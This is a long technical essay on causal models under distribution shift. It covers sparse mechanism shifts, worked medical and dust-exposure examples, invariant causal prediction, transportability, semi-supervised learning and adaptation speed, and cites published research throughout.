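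An older child tends to choose higher starting positions, which changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) alone. Moving the light barriers further along the track, where the ball has lost some speed, changes P(Y|X) but leaves P(X) alone. Each change takes one action, but changing P(Y) while preserving P(X|Y) would require changing both the child's behaviour and the position of the barriers, with each adjusted precisely to suit the other.

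### One change in a chain of three variables

An invented medical example shows how the choice of factorisation affects the count. A disease D influences a test result T, and the test result influences whether a hospital admits the patient, A. The causal graph is D → T → A, and the joint distribution has these two factorisations:

P(D, T, A) = P(D) P(T|D) P(A|T) = P(A) P(T|A) P(D|T).

The reverse factorisation is valid because admission carries no further information about the disease once we know the test result. The table shows what happens when the disease spreads, when the laboratory adopts a test with fewer false positives, and when the hospital loses beds.

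| Probability that a patient | Before | Disease spreads | Better test | Fewer beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the disease | 0.100 | **0.500** | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| tests positive, if diseased | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| tests positive, if healthy | 0.200 | 0.200 | **0.050** | 0.200 |
| is admitted, if positive | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | **0.500** |
| is admitted, if negative | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
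| is admitted | 0.289 | **0.485** | **0.195** | **0.208** |
| tested positive, if admitted | 0.747 | **0.907** | **0.555** | **0.649** |
| tested positive, if not admitted | 0.076 | **0.214** | **0.034** | **0.170** |
| has the disease, if positive | 0.333 | **0.818** | **0.667** | 0.333 |
| has the disease, if negative | 0.014 | **0.111** | **0.012** | 0.014 |

The top five rows belong to the causal factorisation and the bottom five to the reverse one. The spread of the disease and the better test each change one causal factor but all three reverse factors. The loss of beds changes two of the three reverse factors. It leaves P(D|T) unchanged because it affects only what happens after the test.

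Changing P(A) without altering the other two reverse factors would require exactly matched changes to all three causal factors. Suppose the share of patients admitted rises from 29% to 50% while P(T|A) and P(D|T) stay the same. The share of patients with the disease would have to rise from 10% to 14.5%, the test's detection rate from 90% to 94.5%, and its false-positive rate from 20% to 32.1%. The hospital would also have to admit 90.8% of patients who test positive instead of 80%, and 21.5% of those who test negative instead of 10%.

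Sparsity concerns mechanisms, not averages. The spread of the disease also raises the share of positive tests from 27% to 55% and the share of admissions from 29% to 49%, so an analyst who looked only at the three variables separately would find that all of them had shifted. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) derives the general pattern for a linear model of gene activity, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. Let W be the matrix of weights. If an intervention raises the noise term of gene k by an average of α, then the averages of all the genes change by

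α × (column k of (I − W)⁻¹), where (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + …

Higher powers of W correspond to longer causal paths out of gene k. In a chain of three genes with weights of 0.5, a change of 1 in the first becomes 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. Altering one mechanism can therefore change the average of every gene downstream.

### A proof for two variables

Suppose X causes Y, both variables have the same finite number of values, and every combination of values has positive probability. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that if P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, both factors in the reverse direction, P(Y) and P(X|Y), must generally change.

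Now assume, for the sake of contradiction, that P(X|Y) has not changed either. Bayes' rule gives

P′(x) P(y|x) / P′(y) = P(x) P(y|x) / P(y).

Dividing by P(y|x), which is positive, and rearranging gives

P′(x) P(y) = P(x) P′(y).

P(y) and P′(y) each sum to 1, so summing both sides over y gives P′(x) = P(x). This contradicts the assumption that P(X) changed, so P(X|Y) must change.

The effect's distribution changes by

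P′(y) − P(y) = Σ_x P(y|x) [P′(x) − P(x)].

This is zero for every y only if the differences P′(x) − P(x) cancel in every sum. Janzing and Garrido Mejia rule that out by requiring the matrix of joint probabilities to have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of other rows.

The condition can fail. Suppose X is whether a patient is healthy or has one of two strains of a disease, and Y is the result of a test, which can be negative, unclear or positive. The test responds to both strains in the same way. If one strain partly replaces the other, P(X) changes but P(Y) does not. P(X|Y) also changes, so each factorisation has one changed factor, and counting changes no longer favours the causal one.

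The proof also leaves out shifts in which P(Y|X) changes. Perry and colleagues cover both cases by assuming faithfulness, which excludes any independence that results from an exact numerical coincidence. Such a coincidence would occur in the medical example if the test's detection rate fell from 90% to 45% while its false-positive rate rose from 20% to 25%. The share of positive results would stay at 27%, but the chance that a positive patient has the disease would halve from 33% to 17%. Such an exact balance is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could produce it by adjusting the test to keep the number of positive results constant.

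### Is sparsity a finding or a definition?

Janzing and Garrido Mejia start with a set of elementary actions and define the causal graph as one in which each of those actions changes at most one conditional distribution. Sparsity is therefore true by definition for elementary actions, not a discovery about a graph that was already known.

They reverse the usual order to avoid circular definitions. An intervention on X is normally an action that affects other variables only through X, so we need to know the causal graph to recognise one. If we also define the graph by the results of interventions, each definition depends on the other. In a machine we can recognise interventions by tracing the wiring, but it is much less clear which policies count as interventions on a country's gross national product alone.

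In their approach, causal direction depends on the actions available. In one example, X is the total amount of food that the rabbits in a hutch eat in a day and Y is the amount per rabbit. If food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while a drug that increases appetite changes both, so Y causes X. If food is scarce, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while supplying more food changes both, so X causes Y. Adding rabbits therefore changes the mechanism for X when food is plentiful and the mechanism for Y when it is scarce.

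Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this kind of reasoning can make a causal model impossible to refute. In their example, two researchers, Sofia and Omar, discuss variables A and B. Sofia believes A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A becomes fixed at 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. When a later attempt leaves the distribution of A unchanged, she counts it as a success.

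Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B only if the result agrees with her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the original data. They also prove that several requirements for matching actions to interventions, each reasonable on its own, together lead to the same circularity. To avoid this, researchers need an independent restriction on which actions count as which interventions, such as one from an experimental protocol or background knowledge.

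The SMS hypothesis can be abused in the same way. If an analyst finds five changed mechanisms and concludes that there must have been five separate actions, no evidence could count against the claim that each action changes one mechanism. Perry and colleagues concede that sparsity is only a hypothesis about causal systems and is hard to verify.

Despite this objection, the hypothesis is still substantive, because everyday actions might not fit any graph, even on Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition. If the shop's joint advertisement counts as an elementary action alongside the separate ones, neither direction between laptops and rucksacks works, because in both directions at least one action changes two factors. And where researchers already know the graph, as with the ball track, they can measure how many mechanisms differ between two environments.

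### Missing variables and selected data

The number of mechanisms that change also depends on which variables a researcher records. Perry and colleagues suggest that sparse shifts occur in models somewhere between the microscopic laws of physics, which never change, and models with a few simplified variables, in which every mechanism shifts because so many causes are missing.

Leaving out a variable does not always make more mechanisms appear to change. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that if two distributions differ in one mechanism, they still differ in at most one after we drop some variables, as long as no dropped variable is a common cause of two that remain. In the medical example, suppose nobody records the test result, so the graph becomes D → A. The better test then appears as a change in how often the hospital admits healthy patients, from 24% to 13.5%. The frequency of the disease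 and the admission rate for patients who have it stay the same.

Hidden common causes make a shift in a few mechanisms look like a shift in many, as shown earlier for two variables. Nanavati and colleagues work out which mechanisms will appear to change in a larger graph. In their example, a recorded variable X depends on a recorded cause W and a hidden cause Z: X = αZ + γW + noise. If the average of Z rises from 0 to δ, the average of X when W = w changes from γw to γw + αδ.

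The same happens to every recorded variable that Z affects directly. Nanavati and colleagues prove that if the graph has one hidden common cause and only its mechanism changes, then, apart from exceptional parameter values, the conditionals of all its recorded children change and no others do. If the hidden cause had twenty recorded children, a change in its mechanism alone would therefore change twenty conditionals.

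Selection, which determines which cases enter a dataset, produces a different pattern. Suppose researchers have records only of patients the hospital admitted. The hospital then loses beds, and its admission rate for patients with positive tests falls from 80% to 50%, as in the table above.

| Among admitted patients, the probability that a patient | Before | Fewer beds |
|---|---|---|
| has the disease | 0.253 | 0.221 |
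| tested positive, if diseased | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| tested positive, if healthy | 0.667 | 0.556 |

The disease is as common as before and the laboratory uses the same test, yet both recorded mechanisms seem to have shifted. Nanavati and colleagues prove that changing a single selection rule generally alters the observed conditional distribution of every variable that leads to selection, directly or indirectly. A hidden common cause usually leaves some of these distributions unchanged, so the set of affected variables can help distinguish the two cases.

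Nanavati and colleagues tried this on measurements of eleven proteins and related molecules in human immune cells that biologists had collected under different interventions. They first removed the protein PKC from the data to create a hidden common cause. Their method correctly diagnosed confounding and identified three of the four proteins that PKC directly affects in the standard graph, and two that it affects indirectly. In a second test, they kept only the fifth of cells with the highest PKC values and then removed PKC. The method correctly diagnosed selection and found six of the eight variables that lead to PKC. The test is informative because it uses real data, but Nanavati and colleagues created the hidden variable themselves and gave their method the standard graph.

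These results show how the hypothesis could still hold when a shift seems to change many mechanisms, since a change in one unrecorded variable may be responsible. If researchers could always give that explanation, the hypothesis would again be impossible to refute. But a hidden variable should make the same group of mechanisms shift together in many environments, which researchers can check if they have data from enough environments. If the mechanisms that change together differ from one environment to the next, a single hidden variable is a poor explanation.

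Bengio and colleagues expect shifts to be sparse only in an appropriate representation of the data, and they propose to find that representation by assuming that changes are small. However, a search over many representations may find one in which shifts look sparse in the training environments even if they are not sparse elsewhere. The number of mechanisms that change in those environments is therefore weak evidence that shifts are generally sparse. A fairer test is to fix the variables and the graph first, then count the mechanisms that change in environments that were not used to choose them.

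## Which predictions survive a shift without retraining?

A model that predicts Y from X learns to approximate P(Y|X) in its training environment. It stays accurate in a new environment only if that conditional distribution still holds there. P(Y|X) may be a causal mechanism or a mix of several, so whether it still holds depends on the causal graph and on which mechanism the shift changed. A shift can make one model much less accurate without affecting another that was equally accurate in training.

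### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, worked through the possible cases for two variables with no hidden common cause. Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its cause. For example, a biologist may use a DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice (cut and rejoin) a gene's RNA copy. Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

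| What changes | Causal prediction (X → Y) | Anticausal prediction (Y → X) |
|---|---|---|
| the distribution of the cause | P(Y\|X) survives | P(Y\|X) changes, but Bayes' rule can repair it |
| the mechanism | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes |

When a model predicts an effect Y from its cause X, P(Y|X) is the causal mechanism. Under the ICM principle, a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). For example, different species have different genomes but similar splicing machinery, so a model of splicing that works for one species has a fair chance of working for another. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the fitted model may still need adjusting. With limited data, training tends to produce a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

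In anticausal prediction, a change in either the mechanism P(X|Y) or the distribution of the cause, P(Y), alters P(Y|X), as in the weather-station example. If only P(Y) has changed, which is label shift, we can correct the old model without retraining it. We multiply its probability for each value of Y by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

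P′(y|x) = P(y|x) w(y) / Σ_z P(z|x) w(z), where w(y) = P′(y) / P(y).

In the invented pneumonia example from the first section, the share of patients with the disease rises from 0.1% to 5%. The weight is therefore 0.05/0.001 = 50 for pneumonia and 0.95/0.999 = 0.95 for its absence. For a patient with a cough, reweighting the old probabilities of 0.9% and 99.1% gives the correct new probability of pneumonia, 32%.

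A hospital that doesn't know the new frequency of pneumonia can sometimes calculate it from unlabelled data. Since 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do, if a share p of patients have pneumonia, a share 0.1 + 0.8p will cough. If 14% of the new patients cough, p must be 5%. This works only if different distributions of Y always produce different distributions of X, which they did not for the two strains of disease in the previous section.

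It also works only if the mechanism has stayed the same. The share of coughing patients would also reach 14% if pneumonia were as rare as before but pollen had raised the rate of coughing among healthy people from 10% to 13.9%. A patient with a cough would then have a 0.6% chance of pneumonia, not 32%. With a single yes-or-no symptom, unlabelled data cannot distinguish this case from a rise in pneumonia. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest ways to distinguish such cases when the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, but they describe these as rough ideas.

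### A linear example with a cause and an effect

Many prediction problems offer both causes and effects of the target as features. Suppose X1 is a worker's exposure to dust, Y is the damage to the worker's lungs, and X2 is the reading of a breathing test. The graph is X1 → Y → X2, with the equations

X1 := N_1, Y := X1 + N_Y, X2 := bY + N_2.

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b measures how strongly the test responds to damage, and it equals 1 in training. We assume there are enough training data to find the best linear model exactly, so the example has no sampling error.

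The causal predictor, which uses only X1, predicts that Y equals X1. Its error is N_Y, so its mean squared error is 1. The best prediction from both features is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. The weights are equal because, given X1, Y has mean X1 and variance 1, and X2 is Y plus noise that also has variance 1. The error of this prediction is 0.5 N_Y − 0.5 N_2, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A model that uses only X2 predicts ⅔ X2 and has a mean squared error of 0.67.

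If b changes while the two-feature model stays as it was, its error becomes

½(1 − b) X1 + (1 − ½b) N_Y − ½ N_2,

and its mean squared error is therefore

¼(1 − b)² + (1 − ½b)² + ¼ = ½(b² − 3b + 3).

The table compares the three models after several shifts.

| Change after training | Error using X1 | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| the average of X1 rises by 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
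| b falls to 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| b falls to −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Y rises by 2 at every value of X1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.11 |

Suppose first that the new workers have breathed more dust. This changes the distribution of X1 but doesn't harm either model that includes X1. The purely anticausal model, which uses only X2, now underestimates the damage. High damage was rare in training, so this model attributes part of every high reading to noise.

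A slightly less sensitive test, with b = 0.8, barely affects the two-feature model. Its error is 0.62, and refitting it to the new data would only reduce that to 0.61. But if a new device reports its results on a reversed scale, so that b = −1, the two-feature model does much worse than the causal predictor. The two-feature model is better when b is between about 0.38 and 2.62 and worse outside that range, so the test would have to lose more than 60% of its sensitivity before leaving it out reduced the error.

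In the last row, Y's own mechanism changes, for example because an infection adds the same damage at every level of exposure. The causal predictor is now the worst of the three, because X1 carries no information about the infection. The test responds to damage from any cause, so the models that use it partly correct for the change.

Predicting from causal features therefore protects against large changes downstream of Y, but in this example it doubles the error under training conditions. It does not protect against a change in Y's mechanism, and in that case the effects of Y are more useful features.

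A reversed relation can do far more damage when a model has many unstable features. In *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) simulated a target with a few stable causes and a large block of other features that depended on the same causes. In the new environment, the relation between those features and the causes changed sign. A model restricted to the stable causes reached an R² of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as always predicting the average. A model that compressed all the features together scored −15.89.

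Javidian's method restricts a model to the target's Markov blanket, which consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket can therefore include features that do not cause the target. The method assumes that the distribution of the target given the blanket is stable. In the simulation the target had no effects among the features, so the blanket contained only causes. In the dust example the blanket is X1 and X2 together, and predictions from that set fail when b changes sign.

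### Worst-case and average errors

The causal predictor had an error of 1 for every value of b. If b can take any value, no model that uses X1 and X2 can have a lower worst-case error, because when b = 0, X2 is pure noise and no such model can have an error below 1. The error of the two-feature model grows without limit as b moves far from 1.5 in either direction.

Call a set S of features invariant if the distribution of the target Y given S is the same in every training environment. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove that if S is invariant, the best linear model using only S has the lowest worst-case squared error over all new environments where the distribution of Y given S is still the same, whatever happens to the other features. This linear version of the theorem also requires Y to be a linear function of the features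 in S plus independent noise with a fixed distribution.

Researchers can test for invariance across the training environments, but they have to assume that it also holds in environments they have not seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and they believe that nobody can prove anything useful about unseen environments without a similar one. The assumption holds for the direct causes of Y if every shift is an intervention on some variable other than Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. It fails if Y's mechanism changes, as in the last row of the table.

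*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out that, for linear models and a suitable class of environments, the causal coefficients solve a worst-case prediction problem. A statistician might therefore look for them by optimising a model's worst-case performance, which could avoid some of the difficulty of searching for the right causal graph.

The result depends heavily on which environments we consider possible. If we know that b will stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the two-feature model's error never exceeds 0.875, so its worst case is better than the causal predictor's. An engineer may reasonably keep a test in the model if they know roughly how far it can drift, but has good reason to drop it if its scale might be reversed.

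The two-feature model does better over a wider range when errors are averaged across environments. Suppose b varies across new environments with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The two-feature model's average error is then 0.5 + ½s², by the formula above. This exceeds 1 only if s is greater than 1, in which case b would often be below 0 or above 2.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues find the same pattern for a model that pools data from several training environments. If the coefficient that links Y to its effect averages zero across environments, using all the features is never better on average than using only the invariant ones. If the average isn't zero, they prove an advantage for the invariant features only when the coefficient varies enough.

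### Invariant causal prediction

A researcher who doesn't know the causal graph can look for features whose relation to Y stays the same across environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Take every possible subset of the features, including the empty one, and regress Y on it.
2. Test whether the relation is the same in all environments. One version fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
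3. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
4. Report the features that belong to every remaining subset.

The table shows which of the four subsets in the dust example pass with unlimited data when two training environments differ in b, in the average of X1, or in both.

| Subset | b differs | average of X1 differs | both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no features | passes | fails | fails |
| X1 | passes | passes | passes |
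| X2 | fails | fails | fails |
| X1 and X2 | fails | passes | fails |
| **Reported causes** | none | X1 | X1 |

In the first column the algorithm identifies no causes of Y, although X1 is one. Changing the test does not change the distribution of Y, so the data are consistent with none of the features causing Y. The algorithm can identify X1 only if X1 itself shifts.

The last step limits how often the algorithm reports false causes. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a subset that is invariant, the algorithm keeps the true set of direct causes with probability at least 95%. When it does, every feature it reports belongs to that set, so the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if researchers do not know which variables the environments changed.

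The guarantee assumes that Y's mechanism is the same in every environment. If dust did more damage in one environment than in another, X1 would fail the test too. When every subset fails, the algorithm reports no causes, so it misses the true ones without naming any false ones. Peters and colleagues suggest a variant that allows interventions on Y in a few unknown environments, which amounts to assuming that such changes are sparse.

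Finding all the direct causes requires more varied data. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, a separate environment for each feature is enough if an intervention there fixes that feature at a value other than its usual average. For some graphs, a single well-placed intervention is usually enough. The search also takes a lot of computation, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

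Peters and colleagues tried the algorithm on yeast, using activity measurements for 6,170 genes. They treated 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as the other. To make the search feasible, they first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested sets of at most three.

The researchers tested each claim that gene A affects gene B on the strain without gene A, which they had kept out of the analysis. They counted the claim as correct if gene B's activity in that strain was in the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. Six of the algorithm's eight testable claims were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9.2% of the time, and only one or two of each rival method's top eight claims were correct.

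This result is good evidence that invariance carries information about causes in real data, but the method made only eight claims about thousands of genes. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement for model fit, the share of correct claims fell to nine out of 21. Their check also counted indirect effects as correct.

The same conservatism makes the algorithm a poor way to choose features for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that if all the training environments are identical, the algorithm selects no features and can only predict the average of Y. Their method applies a similar test but keeps the invariant subset of features with the lowest prediction error. In the second column of the table, it would choose both X1 and X2, which halves the error.

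That choice is right only if b stays fixed in the future. A method of this kind can exclude a feature only if the feature's relation to Y varied in the training data. When Rojas-Carulla and colleagues simulated data in which some non-causal features never shifted, their method usually kept those features. In other simulations, which they designed so that the target's mechanism never changed, the method predicted as well as a regression on the true causes when it had more than five training environments.

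### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability for cases where researchers know the causal graph and have some idea of what differs between two environments. Researchers make a selection diagram by adding a node for the environment to the graph and drawing an arrow from it to every variable whose mechanism may differ. The conditional distribution of Y given a set of features stays the same in the new environment if, once we know those features, the environment gives no further information about Y.

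In the dust example, a new breathing test adds an arrow from the environment to X2. P(Y|X1) carries over because, once X1 is known, the environment gives no further information about lung damage. P(Y|X1, X2) does not carry over, because the same reading means different things on different devices. If the arrow points to X1 instead, both P(Y|X1) and P(Y|X1, X2) carry over, but P(Y|X2) does not. If it points to Y, none of the three carries over.

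So far this only restates the earlier results in terms of graphs. The theory adds a way to combine pieces from different environments when no single conditional distribution is enough. Suppose a drug cures 30% of young patients and 10% of old ones, and 80% of the patients in a trial were young. The trial's overall cure rate was 26%. In a town where only 30% of patients are young, that figure is wrong, but if age is the only relevant difference, we can combine the trial's results for each age group with the town's own age distribution:

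0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%.

Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions, to work out when such a formula exists in more complicated graphs.

The same approach can rescue the two-feature model after the breathing test changes. Damage is unrecorded in the new environment, but exposure and test readings are available. In the linear model their covariance is b times the variance of X1, so we can estimate b without any labels. The best prediction is then

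(X1 + bX2) / (1 + b²),

with a mean squared error of 1/(1 + b²). At b = −1 the repaired model has an error of 0.5, against 3.5 for the old model and 1 for the causal predictor.

The repair works only if the diagram correctly shows which mechanism changed. Suppose the test is unchanged and the effect of exposure on damage has reversed instead, so that Y = −X1 + N_Y. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is the same as when the test reverses, so identifying which mechanism changed requires information beyond unlabelled data. Anyone who assumed that the test had changed would apply the same repair, get the sign of every prediction wrong, and have an error of 6.5.

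Schölkopf and colleagues note that transportability describes what two environments share in terms of conditional independence, which cannot express every kind of stability. For example, the function that connects a cause to its effect may stay the same while the noise changes. The conditional distribution of the effect given the cause then differs between environments, but the function can still be reused.

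### When should unlabelled data help?

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction also gives a testable claim about semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X). In causal prediction, the ICM principle implies that P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), so Schölkopf and colleagues predicted that the extra inputs would be useless. In anticausal prediction, P(X) and P(Y|X) depend on the same mechanism, so the extra inputs may help.

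In the earlier example of a fair coin and a measurement with peaks near 8 and 12, the task might be to infer the coin's side from the measurement. Unlabelled measurements are enough to find the two peaks and place the boundary midway between them. A few labelled examples then show which peak belongs to which side.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, derive how fast errors fall in the two cases. Let m be the number of labelled examples and n the number of unlabelled inputs. When there is no shift, the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible predictor, shrinks roughly in proportion to

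k/m in causal prediction and (k′ + 1)/(m + n) in anticausal prediction,

where k is the number of possible inputs and k′ is the number of classes. Unlabelled inputs appear only in the second expression. If P(Y|X) has changed in a causal task, the excess error never disappears, however much labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled data from the new one the learner has.

These results assume that the learner knows the general form of each distribution, such as a normal curve, and can recover the separate classes from the mixture of all inputs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Some mixtures cannot be separated, and even when the classes can be separated, unlabelled data do not show which class is which.

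Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction by re-analysing other researchers' published results. They classified each dataset as causal, as anticausal or having a hidden common cause, or as unclear.

- **Eight benchmark datasets for classification:** unlabelled data gave no significant improvement on the only causal dataset but helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones.
- **26 datasets from a public repository:** the method here was self-training, in which a model labels new inputs itself and then learns from them. It did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal datasets but helped on several of the others.
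- **31 regression datasets:** unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but made no consistent difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is weak. The three collections together had only 13 causal datasets, and failing to find a significant gain on so few does not show that there was none. Schölkopf and colleagues also describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective. They counted a dataset as causal if they believed the relation was mainly causal.

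In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on language tasks. They classed a task as causal if people produced the output in response to the input, as when a linguist marks the grammatical structure of a sentence. They classed it as anticausal if the output came first, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film leads to the text of a review. The table shows their averages from published studies, with the figures for unlabelled data in percentage points.

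| Published result | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain from unlabelled data | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) | 0.011 |
| gain from adapting to a new environment | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) | 0.023 |

The first row agrees with the prediction on average, but the gains had a standard deviation of 4.23 on causal tasks, compared with 2.05 on anticausal ones. Unlabelled data seem to have helped considerably in some causal tasks and hurt in others, whereas the theory predicts little effect in each. The two groups also differ in the kind of output they require. Most of the causal tasks require a complicated output, such as a summary or a sentence's structure, while typical anticausal tasks require only a choice among a few labels. Jin and colleagues warn of selection bias and of differences in how much effort researchers have put into each task.

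The second row is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues expected adaptation to work better in causal tasks because the mechanism should be the same in both environments. But they measured the gain over an unadapted model, which should already have done well if P(Y|X) were the same. A large gain could equally mean that P(Y|X) had changed and the model had to relearn it.

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version they chose as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the score for predicting the effect by 2 to 4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for comparing texts, and the score for recovering the cause by 38 points. However, their method for learning from unlabelled data may have favoured the anticausal task, because it trains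 a model to remove noise, which is what recovering the clean cause from the noisy effect requires.

Large language models are also a problem for the prediction. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, which greatly improves their ability to summarise and parse sentences, and Jin and colleagues class both tasks as causal. These tasks may not be purely causal, though. The grammar that shapes a sentence also guides the linguist who marks its structure, so it is a common cause of the input and the output. Jin and colleagues mention shared grammar and meaning as a possible source of confounding. If the tasks are confounded in this way, the theory allows unlabelled text to help, but the 55 results they classed as causal are a weaker test of it.

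## Does a causal model adapt faster after a shift?

When a shift makes a model inaccurate, its users can often collect a few examples from the new environment and continue training. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model organised by causal mechanisms needs fewer of these examples, because it only has to relearn the mechanisms that changed. It could need far fewer if the SMS hypothesis is right that few mechanisms change.

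### Why unchanged mechanisms need no relearning

Suppose that a model stores each mechanism in a separate module, and that training adjusts each module's parameters to raise the log-probability of the new examples. The module for P(Y|X) has parameters θ. In a new environment with distribution P′, the average gradient for this module, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment, is

Σ_x P′(x) Σ_y P′(y|x) ∇ log p_θ(y|x).

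If the module has learned the mechanism exactly and the mechanism has not changed, P′(y|x) equals p_θ(y|x), and the inner sum becomes Σ_y ∇p_θ(y|x). This is the gradient of Σ_y p_θ(y|x), which always equals 1, so the gradient is zero however much P(X) has changed.

The result requires accurate training, the correct parents and an unchanged mechanism. A module for P(X|Y), which has the wrong parents, generally has a non-zero gradient when P(X) changes, because P(X|Y) changes too. The result also holds only on average over many examples, so a single example still moves an unchanged module a little, and a small sample can move it in the wrong direction.

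Bengio and colleagues then count parameters for two variables with N possible values each, where X causes Y. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y|X), and the anticausal model stores P(Y) and P(X|Y). A distribution over N values has N − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A conditional table contains N such distributions, so both models have N² − 1 free parameters.

| What changes | Causal model must relearn | Anticausal model must relearn | If N = 10 |
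|---|---|---|---|
| P(X), the distribution of the cause | N − 1 | N² − 1 | 9 against 99 |
| P(Y\|X), the effect's mechanism | N(N − 1) | N² − 1 | 90 against 99 |

In standard learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. By that reasoning, the causal model should need about an eleventh as many examples when the cause changes, but only 9% fewer when the effect's mechanism changes.

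The main experiment tested the more favourable case. Bengio and colleagues simulated variables with ten values, trained both models on plenty of data, and then replaced P(X) while keeping P(Y|X). They did 10,000 runs, using 100 training distributions and 100 new distributions for each. The two models performed equally well at the start and end, but the causal model improved faster in between, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples.

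### Using adaptation speed to find the causal direction

If the causal model adapts faster, a learner that doesn't know the causal direction can find it by training a model for each direction and comparing how quickly they adapt after a shift. Bengio and colleagues use this comparison in their meta-transfer objective. The method needs data from many shifts, but the learner doesn't need to know what changed in any of them.

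After each shift, both models predict every new example before updating on it. Let L_{X→Y} be the product of the probabilities that the first model gives to the examples as they arrive, and L_{Y→X} the same product for the second. A model that adapts quickly gives the later examples higher probabilities, so its product is larger. The learner's belief that X causes Y is σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), where γ is an adjustable number, and it changes γ to reduce the loss

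−log[σ(γ) L_{X→Y} + (1 − σ(γ)) L_{Y→X}].

The gradient of this loss is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where σ(γ) is the belief in X→Y and Δ = log L_{X→Y} − log L_{Y→X}. If the belief starts at 0.5 and Δ = 2, the update moves the belief towards σ(2) ≈ 0.88. In simulations with 10 and 100 values per variable, the belief reached 1 within 500 shifts. Short trials work best, because with enough data both models fit the new distribution equally well.

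Bengio and colleagues also tested a learner that was given only two mixtures of the causal variables, made by rotating the data by 45 degrees. Using the same objective, it recovered the rotation that separated the variables. This is a very simple version of the problem, since the learner had only one angle to find.

The belief provably converges on whichever direction has the higher average log-likelihood during adaptation. The method therefore finds the true direction only if the causal model adapts faster to the shifts in the data.

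### Distance matters more than the number of parameters

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that it sometimes does not. They point out that the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the training method in question, do not depend on how many parameters have to change. If a model takes one step per example and averages its parameters over T steps, its expected error is at most

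(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T).

Here c sets the step size, B is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and δ is the squared distance from the model's starting parameters to the best parameters for the new distribution. B is the same for both models, so their guarantees differ because of δ.

In the earlier medical example, the causal model stores P(D) and P(T|D) for the disease D and the test result T. The parameters in models of this kind are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. The table gives δ on that scale for three changes.

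| Change | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| the disease spreads from 10% to 50% of patients | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| the test becomes useless and is positive for a random 50% | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| the test becomes useless and is positive for a random 5% | 28.9 | 10.4 |

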